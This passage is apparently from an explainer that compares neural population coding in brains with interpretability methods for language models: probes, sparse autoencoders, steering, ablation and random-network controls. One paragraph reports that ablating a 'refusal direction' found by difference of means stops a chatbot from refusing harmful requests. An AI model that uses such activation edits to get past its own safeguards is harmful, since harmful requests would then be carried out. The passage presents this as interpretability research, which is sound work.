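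In 1986 the same method worked for movements in three dimensions. Monkeys reached from a central button to eight buttons around it, and 224 of the 282 recorded neurons fitted the cosine model. None were sharply tuned to one or two neighbouring directions. The direction of movement generally fell within the 95% confidence region around the population vector.

Each coordinate of the population vector is a weighted sum of firing rates, and therefore a direction in activation space. Each coordinate draws on many neurons, each neuron contributes to several coordinates, and reading the code requires no interaction between neurons. It is less clear whether the motor system itself relies on such a code. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* favours a different account, in which the population's state evolves over time according to its own rules. Vaccari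 and colleagues describe this as the current view of motor cortex, in which the population produces rhythmic patterns that generate movement, regardless of what each neuron correlates with.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

A cosine-tuned neuron is ambiguous about a single variable. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory, respond to several variables at once. Vaccari and colleagues trace the term "mixed selectivity" to a 2013 study of these neurons. In that study, two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then had to recognise a matching sequence. In others, they saw the two objects beside a third and had to look at the original two in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

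The researchers analysed 237 neurons. One responded mainly to two of the objects, but only when they followed one particular first object in the recall task, so no simple label fits it. When the researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two kinds of test, a decoder could still identify the kind of test from the population's activity more accurately than chance.

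Responses to combinations are useful because they allow more questions to be answered with a weighted sum. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is present. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* each have an activation of 0 or 1. No weighted sum of the two with a threshold can compute XOR because, as with *wig* and *leg*, the sums for the two "yes" cases add up to the same total as the sums for the two "no" cases.

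One more neuron solves the problem if it responds only when *a* and *b* are both on:

| *a* | *b* | Combination neuron | *a* + *b* − 2 × combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neurons for *wi* and *le* served the same purpose in the letter example. A third neuron with activation *a* + *b* would not have helped, because the later neuron could already form that sum. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish linear mixed selectivity, where a neuron's response is a weighted sum of its responses to separate variables, from non-linear mixed selectivity, where it isn't. Only the non-linear kind adds a dimension. With two neurons, the four cases are the corners of a square in activation space. The combination neuron lifts one corner out of the plane. Of the 16 ways to sort four cases into "yes" and "no", a weighted sum with a threshold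 can compute 14 from the two pure neurons and all 16 from all three neurons.

The 2013 study used this kind of count to measure dimensionality, the number of axes needed to locate a set of activity patterns. Because noise makes dimensions hard to count directly, the researchers estimated how many yes/no sortings of the 24 conditions a linear decoder could learn, then took the base-2 logarithm of that number. In the delay after the second object, the estimate reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, which corresponds to about 16.8 million sortings. Simulated neurons that had similar noise but each responded to only one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions, or fewer than 256 sortings. The estimates for populations of more than 237 neurons are partly an extrapolation, because the researchers had to add artificial neurons, which they made from the recorded ones by swapping the labels of the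 objects.

Across the 12 conditions of the recall task, the dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys responded correctly and significantly lower when they made mistakes, even though a decoder could identify both objects equally well in both cases. This analysis used the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The difference remained after subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response but disappeared after subtracting the non-linear part. One explanation is that on error trials the monkeys remembered the objects but lacked the combinations needed to choose the right response.

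### How common is mixed selectivity?

Vaccari and colleagues report mixed selectivity in sensory, motor, prefrontal and parietal areas, but neurons do not always mix every variable. In one person with tetraplegia, neurons in a parietal area fell into separate groups for the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, the neurons' activity depended on both the side of the body and whether the person was imagining or attempting a movement.

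Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information*, also found a partial mixture. Two monkeys performed three tasks in each session while electrodes recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. Some components of the population's activity represented the task or a stimulus's position independently of the other, and another component represented an interaction between the two. Much of this evidence comes from signals that combine the spikes of several nearby neurons, so it supports conclusions about the population more strongly than conclusions about single cells.

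Neurons selective for a single variable can also be common. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, trained two monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. The monkeys couldn't plan a movement until a later colour cue indicated how to respond. Of 691 prefrontal neurons, 117 were selective for the decision, and 68 of those (58%) were selective for nothing else the researchers tested. The same was true of only about a third of the neurons selective for the first number and a third of those selective for the second.

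Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron that looks pure may be a mixed neuron tested on too few variables. The warning is fair for any one experiment, but it could be used to dismiss every pure neuron, since no experiment can vary everything. A study's count of pure neurons is best read as relative to the variables tested.

### Learning can make neurons less mixed

Training may explain some of the disagreement. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques starting in their first session with a new XOR rule. On each trial the animals saw blue or green, then a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue with a square and green with a diamond, but not the other two pairs. The animals only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. As they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that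 would bring no reward.

Wójcik and colleagues sampled 376 neurons over several weeks and divided the sessions into four stages. At first, the population carried information about colour, shape and their XOR combination, and the neurons' preferences looked like a random mixture of the three. By the last stage, decoders were worse at reading colour and shape but as good as before at reading XOR. They were also worse at reading the shape's width, which had never predicted reward. The researchers also found a fall in dimensionality, which they measured as the average accuracy of decoders on all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups.

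The neurons' preferences moved towards a "minimal" model, in which neurons respond strongly only to the XOR of colour and shape. Such a neuron has non-linear mixed selectivity when described in terms of colour and shape, but pure selectivity when described in terms of the rule, because it responds to whether a reward is coming. As with the dogs, cars and boats, whether a neuron looks mixed or pure can depend on the list of concepts used to describe it.

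A signal for XOR could also reflect the expectation of a reward or preparation for a movement. In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues therefore introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, that played the same roles as blue and green. They looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the animal couldn't yet predict the reward. With learning, a decoder trained to tell blue from green became better at telling pink from khaki, and one trained on pink and khaki became better at telling blue from green. This suggests that the population had come to use a common format to represent each colour's role in the task.

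The study can't show how any one neuron changed, because the electrodes moved between sessions and sampled new cells each time. It also doesn't refute the 2013 result. Wójcik and colleagues trained their macaques on one fixed rule, and they suggest that animals trained on a task in parts, or switching between tasks, may need to keep more variables available. A high-dimensional code makes many distinctions readable, including ones the current task doesn't need, while a simpler code loses some of those distinctions but carries over more easily to new cases.

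### Concept cells

The best-known evidence for highly selective neurons comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their epilepsy. In a first session, the researchers showed the patients pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings to find ones that activated a neuron. In a later session, they showed several different views of what those pictures showed.

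One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for almost none of the other 80 pictures. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. The name looks nothing like her face, so the response must depend on something more abstract than her appearance.

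The 993 recorded units included single neurons and small groups of neurons that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. Cells that respond this way later became known as concept cells.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that each concept had a cell of its own. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects. In half an hour, the researchers could also test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient would recognise, so they would have been very lucky to find a neuron that responded to just one of them. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* adds that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

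Suppose someone recognises 10,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. In a session with 42 neurons and 88 pictures, the expected number of responsive neurons would be at most 42 × 88/10,000, or about 0.37. Waydo and colleagues analysed 34 sessions of about this size and found an average of 7.9 responsive neurons per session.

They used such counts to estimate sparseness, the fraction of stimuli to which a neuron responds. If a neuron responds to *s* of *S* pictures, and every value of the sparseness *a* was equally likely beforehand, the probability density of *a* is

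*p*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S*−*s*)

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value is 1%, but the density is broad. Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to all the neurons in a session, including those that never responded, and concluded that *a* is probably between 0.2% and 1%.

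That is very sparse, but the region has about a billion neurons, so at a sparseness of 0.54% a typical picture would activate some five million of them. If a person recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Each concept is therefore still spread over many neurons, which it shares with other concepts.

These figures could be too high. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session, so researchers never detect them, and the pictures showed things the patients knew well. Perhaps the neurons track only a few hundred things that are currently relevant. Each neuron would then respond to one or a few of them, but a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

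*An extension of the localist representation theory* defends the stronger view that grandmother cells are widespread. It quotes one definition that requires a neuron to code for one familiar thing and not directly contribute to representing anything else. A neuron that responds to 50 things doesn't meet that definition unless all 50 count as one concept. The cast of *Friends* might count as one, but grouping things this way becomes less convincing as the list grows.

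### The case for still studying single neurons

Neuroscientists still analyse single neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, argue that doing so reveals things that averages hide. Neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things, so brain scans, which combine the activity of many neurons, can't detect concept cells.

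Arruda and Quian Quiroga also reply to a rival explanation, that some of these cells are "feature neurons" responding to visual similarity. The study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. The responses to single identities came after about 438 milliseconds, which they consider too late for visual perception. They give the example of a neuron that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They see this as an association learned from experience. This example is less decisive than responses to written names, because their explanation doesn't account for why the neuron ignored Stallone.

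Context seems to affect concept neurons less than prefrontal neurons, as Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. Identifying concept neurons individually also makes new experiments possible. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, patients learned a story about particular people or things. The neurons for those concepts became active together again during deep sleep, though not in the order of the story. Coarser information may still be distributed across neurons in the same region. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* found that groups of neurons, from a total of 721, jointly encoded five visual categories.

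A few neurons may carry most of the information in a population. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) describes work in which information seemed to grow steadily as researchers added randomly chosen neurons. The growth was an artefact, because only a small fraction of the neurons were informative and larger random samples were more likely to include them. A well-chosen small group carried nearly all the information in the recorded population.

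### Decodable does not mean used

A decoder built by an experimenter shows that a population's activity contains information about a variable, but the rest of the brain may combine the same neurons' activity differently. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. Before a movement to the left, the rates are 12 and 8, and before a movement to the right, they are 8 and 12. The difference between the rates identifies the direction of the movement, but the sum is 20 in both cases, so the muscle responds the same way.

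Activity that cancels out in this way lies in what neuroscientists call the null space of the readout. Such activity could explain how motor cortex prepares a movement while the arm stays still, but researchers disagree about how well this explanation fits. A commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space* compares that work with experiments by the group that devised the population vector. In those experiments, the vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement while the monkey was waiting, so some of the waiting activity lay outside the null space, although it isn't clear how much. According to the commentary, only one of the groups required the monkeys to keep their eyes still, and gaze direction affects these neurons.

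In one prefrontal experiment, decoders could identify both objects even on trials where the monkeys made errors, so decodable information about the objects was not enough for a correct response. Early in learning, prefrontal neurons in Wójcik and colleagues' macaques carried information about the width of a shape, even though width was irrelevant to the reward.

Comparing correct and error trials gives better evidence that the brain uses a signal than decoding alone. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn in the direction given by the XOR of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the correct direction on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in primary visual cortex. The mice took about as long on error trials, which makes it less likely that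 they had stopped paying attention. But some other failure could have caused both the wrong turn and the drop in information. To show that the brain uses a signal, researchers need to change it and observe a change in behaviour.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The same mathematics applies to brains and artificial networks. A weighted sum of two pure inputs can't compute XOR, but adding a combination neuron makes this possible. When researchers train their own decoder on any system, it may extract information that the system itself doesn't use. In either kind of network, a neuron may also appear pure only because of the inputs researchers have tried.

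A brain responds differently each time to the same stimulus, so spreading a variable over many neurons lets it average out some of the noise. This benefit hardly applies to a trained language model, because a trained artificial network normally produces the same activations for the same input. Even in brains, averaging has limits because neurons' fluctuations are often correlated. If *N* neurons have the same tuning and the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N* times that of a single neuron. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand neurons are no better than ten independent ones. Panzeri and colleagues explain that in more varied populations, correlations can hurt, help or make no difference. The harmful ones make the population's activity look like its response to a slightly different stimulus.

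Spikes also have no direct counterpart in a standard language model. Panzeri and colleagues describe evidence that the precise timing of spikes carries information that firing rates don't, whereas an artificial neuron's output for a given input is a single number. Nerve cells are also more complicated than artificial neurons. Fitch argues that each nerve cell computes a non-linear function of its inputs comparable to a neural network of the 1990s, partly because its branches process signals before the cell fires. A single nerve cell may therefore correspond better to a group of artificial neurons than to one. The fact that a nerve cell is a physical unit also doesn't settle whether the axes of a network's activation space deserve special treatment.

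The largest practical difference between studying brains and studying artificial networks is how much of the activity researchers can record and change. The brain studies here recorded hundreds of neurons, or at most somewhat more than a thousand, and often pooled cells from different sessions as if they had been active together. In an open language model, researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as their computing power allows. They can also switch off any neuron, or change the activity along any direction, to see whether the output depends on it.

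## How is a direction found and used to explain a network?

A layer has infinitely many directions, and most of them don't correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers find useful ones by comparing a network's activations on labelled examples or by looking for patterns in its activations on ordinary text. They then change the activations along a direction and check whether the network's output changes as expected.

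### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a layer's activations are approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

*h* ≈ *b* + *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list of the layer's activations, *b* is a fixed baseline, each *v* is a direction of length 1, and each *x* is the strength of a concept. The toy models of superposition were designed to have roughly this form.

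In 2013, researchers found that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction encoded gender. Such results depended heavily on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

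The strong version of the hypothesis is that all of a network's concepts are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Researchers have already found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and set of inputs for each claim, and whether the concept can merely be read from the activations or the network also uses it.

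A linear code can look non-linear if researchers test for the wrong concept. In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white discs, and tried to read the state of each square from a weighted sum of activations. They were right only 62–75% of the time when they labelled the discs "black" or "white", but 99% of the time when they used "mine" or "yours", from the player's point of view.

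*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that learning to predict the next token produces linear concept directions. This is plausible because a transformer's final step scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. But the theory covers only that layer, and experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Whether a relation is linear may also depend on the training data. In two language models, a linear formula could predict a country's capital from the country, but not a company's CEO from the company. The relations that worked tended to be those whose members often appear together in the training text.

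### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher collects examples with and without a concept, records the activations on each, and subtracts the mean without the concept from the mean with it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the examples are three sentences about dogs and three about other things:

| Sentence | A | B | 0.6A + 0.8B | 0.8A − 0.6B |
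|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 12 | 5 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog 2 | 8 | 8 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Dog 3 | 4 | 11 | 11.2 | −3.4 |
| Other 1 | 9 | 1 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Other 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Other 3 | 1 | 7 | 6.2 | −3.4 |

The mean is (8, 8) for the dog sentences and (5, 4) for the others. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Neither neuron's activation alone separates the dog sentences from the others. For example, A is 4 for one dog sentence and 9 for one of the others. But the weighted sum 0.6A + 0.8B is 11.2 for every dog sentence and 6.2 for every other sentence, although with real activations the sums would vary within each group.

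The method assumes that the two sets of examples differ, on average, only in the concept, which is hard to arrange. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them, used 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. The model under study wrote the examples without the concept, and a different language model wrote those with it. The difference of means could therefore include a difference in the two models' writing styles.

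A linear probe needs the same kind of labelled data. It is also a weighted sum of activations, but training chooses the weights to predict the labels as accurately as possible. The method assumes that a weighted sum with a threshold can separate the examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes trained in 2023 that could read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models, and distinguish true statements from false ones across many topics.

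Concept activation vectors, which date from 2018, also come from training a linear classifier on examples with and without a concept. Researchers then measure how sensitive the network's output is to small movements along the vector. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites later studies in which the explanations were inconsistent and depended strongly on the examples used to define the concept.

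A good direction for reading a concept can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose neuron A's activation is the strength of a concept plus some unrelated quantity, and neuron B's is the unrelated quantity alone. The best probe is A − B, because subtracting B removes the unrelated quantity. But the concept affects only A, so steering along A − B would also change B unnecessarily. The difference of means gives the right steering direction here, as long as the unrelated quantity has the same average in both sets of examples.

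Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the distinction between steering vectors and probes precise. If a neuron is measured in units half as large, all its activations double. Its entry in a steering vector must then double too, but its weight in a probe must halve to give the same reading. Both are lists with one number per neuron, but treating them as the same object requires an additional assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in activation space.

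### Directions from unlabelled activations

Principal component analysis doesn't need labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Using a component as a concept direction assumes that the concept is a major source of variation in the data.

In the dog example it isn't. The six points vary most along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the dog direction. The readings along this component are the same for the dog sentences as for the others (last column of the table). In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues computed principal components from only the examples that contained the concept, so the components may capture how those examples differ from one another instead of what they share.

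The result also depends on the scale of each neuron. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it quadruples the neuron's variance and can change which direction comes first. Yao and colleagues point out that the difference of means doesn't have this problem, because it scales with the activations.

Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious way to work without labels, since researchers use them to find thousands of concept directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations that the first one produces for ordinary text. It has an encoder, which computes a strength *z* for each learned direction, and a decoder, which adds up the directions *d* to rebuild the activations:

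*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights *W*, the constants *b* and *c*, and the directions *d* to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active directions, weighted by *λ*. Some newer versions limit the number of active directions instead. Each learned direction is a candidate concept. To label a direction, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate that direction most and ask it for a label.

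Suppose the activations (3, 4) are common in a two-neuron layer, and every learned direction has length 1. Two directions along the neurons' axes can rebuild (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4, and the sparsity term then adds a penalty of 7*λ*. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with strength 5 and a penalty of 5*λ*, so training favours the single direction. That is the right choice if (3, 4) represents one concept, but the autoencoder would also learn a single direction for two separate concepts that often occur together, because the penalty falls by the same amount.

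The method assumes that each concept is a direction, that few concepts are active at once, and that the sparsest description is the one the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method works when the first two assumptions hold. The researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for every input, recovered 43%.

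That fourth type recovered 99.9% of the directions when they were all equally common, while the other three recovered almost none. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find the true directions, but a good reconstruction isn't evidence that they have. This matters for the debate about single neurons, because a language model's neurons may look better or worse than an autoencoder's directions depending on how closely those directions match the true ones.

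### Reading, removing and adding a concept

To read a concept's strength from the activations *h*, one projects them onto the concept's direction *v* by computing the weighted sum *h*·*v*. Apart from the baseline, this sum equals the concept's strength only if the other active concepts' directions are at right angles to *v*. Otherwise it also includes a fraction of those concepts' strengths, as in the pentagon.

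Ablation removes the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

For the first dog sentence, *h* is (12, 5) and *h*·*v* is 11.2. Ablation subtracts 11.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6.72, 8.96), and leaves (5.28, −3.96). The reading along *v* is now zero. But the three sentences without dogs had readings of 6.2, so the network wouldn't normally produce a reading of zero when dogs are absent. If B is a ReLU neuron, an activation of −3.96 is also impossible. Any change in behaviour could result from these unusual activations rather than from the loss of the concept.

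Ablation also damages concepts whose directions overlap with *v*. In the pentagon, removing one of the five directions shortens its two neighbours by 5% and the other two by 41%.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *av*

With *a* = −5, the first dog sentence's activations change from (12, 5) to (9, 1), the same as those of the first sentence about something else. With *a* = 5, (9, 1) becomes (12, 5). In real networks, researchers have to find a suitable *a* by trial, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the network produce nonsense. The direction can come from any of the methods above, or from the fixed vector that a single MLP neuron adds to the residual stream.

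With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often set the strength of a direction *d* to a chosen value *α* instead of adding a fixed amount. They compute the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations *h*, change the direction's strength from *z* to *α*, rebuild the activations, and add back whatever the original reconstruction had missed (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). The other terms cancel, leaving *h* + (*α* − *z*)*d*. This is ordinary steering with an amount that depends on how active the direction already was.

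The same vector can be used in several of these ways. In experiments on how chatbots refuse harmful requests, researchers found a "refusal direction" by taking a difference of means. Adding the vector at its full length induced refusal, and removing its direction prevented it. Yao and colleagues note that the vector's length matters when adding it but not when removing its direction, so the two results support slightly different claims.

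Steering became widely known in 2024, when Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, then used the direction to make the model mention the bridge in its answers. *AxBench* later compared steering methods by having another language model score each response for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Asking the model to include the concept (prompting) worked best, followed by training it further (fine-tuning). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts, and difference of means was among the best methods for detection.

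Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the directions did poorly in *AxBench* partly because they were badly labelled. They matched directions to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the best matches. Steering with these worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but worse than prompting. Some of the improvement could come from testing only directions that matched a tag well. Relying on tags also gives up one of the method's main attractions, its ability to find and label concepts nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 introduced a "turn-averaged" variant of the method.

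### Why interventions are stronger evidence

Successfully reading a concept from a network's activations shows that they contain information about it, but later layers may not use that information, just as the rest of the brain may not use a signal that an experimenter can decode. If changing the activations along a direction changes the output in the way we would expect for that concept, we have much stronger evidence that the network uses the direction.

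Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 shows how the two kinds of evidence can differ. A Claude model answered "Green" when asked for the colour of grass, and two directions with almost identical descriptions were active. Both responded to text about green and raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The two directions differed in which later directions they affected. The one that mattered was connected to many directions for naming colours, while the other was connected mainly to directions for writing colours as computer codes. When the question was instead about green's code, suppressing this second direction changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Its label, "green", was accurate but omitted the direction's specialised use.

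Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking directions. In each group, only one direction affected the answer to a given prompt, and a language model had to guess which. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each direction. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each direction promoted and its connections to later directions. The test was small and preliminary, but the usual way of labelling directions, which relies on those texts alone, was barely better than chance at predicting which direction would affect the answer.

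Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an on/off input, and the output is on if either component is on. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input, so these tests could wrongly suggest that neither matters. Turning A on while the input is off reveals its role, because the output turns on.

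Steering can also wrongly suggest that a network uses a direction, by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron A tracks a concept but no later neuron responds to A. Neuron B never varies in normal use, but the output would change if it did. A direction that combines A and B passes both tests, because its reading follows the concept through A and steering along it changes the output through B. But the network isn't using the concept at this layer. Testing A and B separately would reveal the problem, which is one practical reason to look at neurons even when the explanation is about directions.

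### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to the people's emotions. The cause was a statistical error. With thousands of measurements, some will seem to show an effect by chance, and the standard analyses of the time often didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many methods for explaining networks have a similar weakness, and recommends repeating each analysis on a network with random weights. If the random network gives an equally good result, the result isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned. With 100 random networks, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/101, where *k* is the number that do at least as well as the trained network.

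*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests of linear probes:

- Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in the random networks, although the later layers came closer to being so.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
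- Probes for the coordinates of places explained about 45% of the variance using only a small model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them. After passing through random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones, but most of what a probe could read had been there from the start.

A probe can succeed on a random network without being wrong, because a random layer scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it. The probe can still read properties that depend mostly on which words are present. Its score on the random network measures how much of its success comes from the input alone, so the useful number is how much higher a probe scores on the trained network.

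Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of several models from the open Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. A language model wrote a description of each direction, and they tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activated it. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones. The scores fell to about chance when they replaced the word vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence of a word, so the test did not produce high scores for every network.

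The directions were different, however. In the random networks, most responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how easy a direction is to describe, whether or not the network had to learn it. For example, a direction that responds only to the word "dog" is easy to describe in any network.

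Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, in which the language model was real but the autoencoder was partly random. In one version, they kept every learned direction within about 37° of a random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their directions, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing specific facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The similar scores cast doubt on the tests, but they don't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing. A direction 37° from its random start can have an overlap of 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to that start, which could be enough to detect or edit the concept.

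### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues list language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and others that represent numbers along a spiral. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line as it goes, compare the count with the width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

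A linear probe could read the character count almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985), but the model represented the count along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. The curve appeared when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and they needed six principal components to capture 95% of its variance. Averaging first removed most of the unrelated variation that makes principal components unreliable.

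A curve is useful because a weighted sum can be highest at 40 characters and lower at both 20 and 60, whereas along a straight line it can only rise or fall steadily. On a circle, for example, if each count is a point at angle *θ*, its projection onto the direction at angle *φ* is cos(*θ* − *φ*), which peaks when the angles match, as in the motor neurons with cosine tuning. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle but works on the same principle. Some of the model's attention components rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width, which produces a strong signal when the count is a certain distance from the limit.

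Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the space that contains it harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. At the end of a 42-character line, they also replaced the average activations for a count of 42 with those for other counts, and doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A method related to sparse autoencoders learned a dictionary of directions, ten of which described the same curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and neighbouring ranges overlapped, like the broad receptive fields in coarse coding. Both descriptions are accurate, but the curve shows that the ten directions belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of splitting such a structure into separate pieces a "complexity tax". Automatic labels don't reliably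 show how the pieces are related. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open language models, found similar position-sensitive directions, but the automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

The curve still partly fits the linear representation hypothesis, because it lies in a six-dimensional space that researchers can project onto, ablate and edit, just as they can with a single direction. But a researcher who studied only the probe's direction would have been able to read the count accurately while misunderstanding how the model uses it.

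### Directions for words in their places

A plain sum of concept directions also can't represent order, which is another case of the binding problem. If "cats chase dogs" is the sum of one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" has the same sum.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, tests a method from cognitive science for recording each word's role in a sentence. The method multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role, then adds the results. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a list of four numbers. A subject's numbers go in the first two places and an object's in the last two, with zeros in the other places. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" is then (1, 2, 3, 1)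 and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1, 1, 2), whereas adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) for both. In a trained network the role vectors aren't this simple, so each word and role can affect every number in the list.

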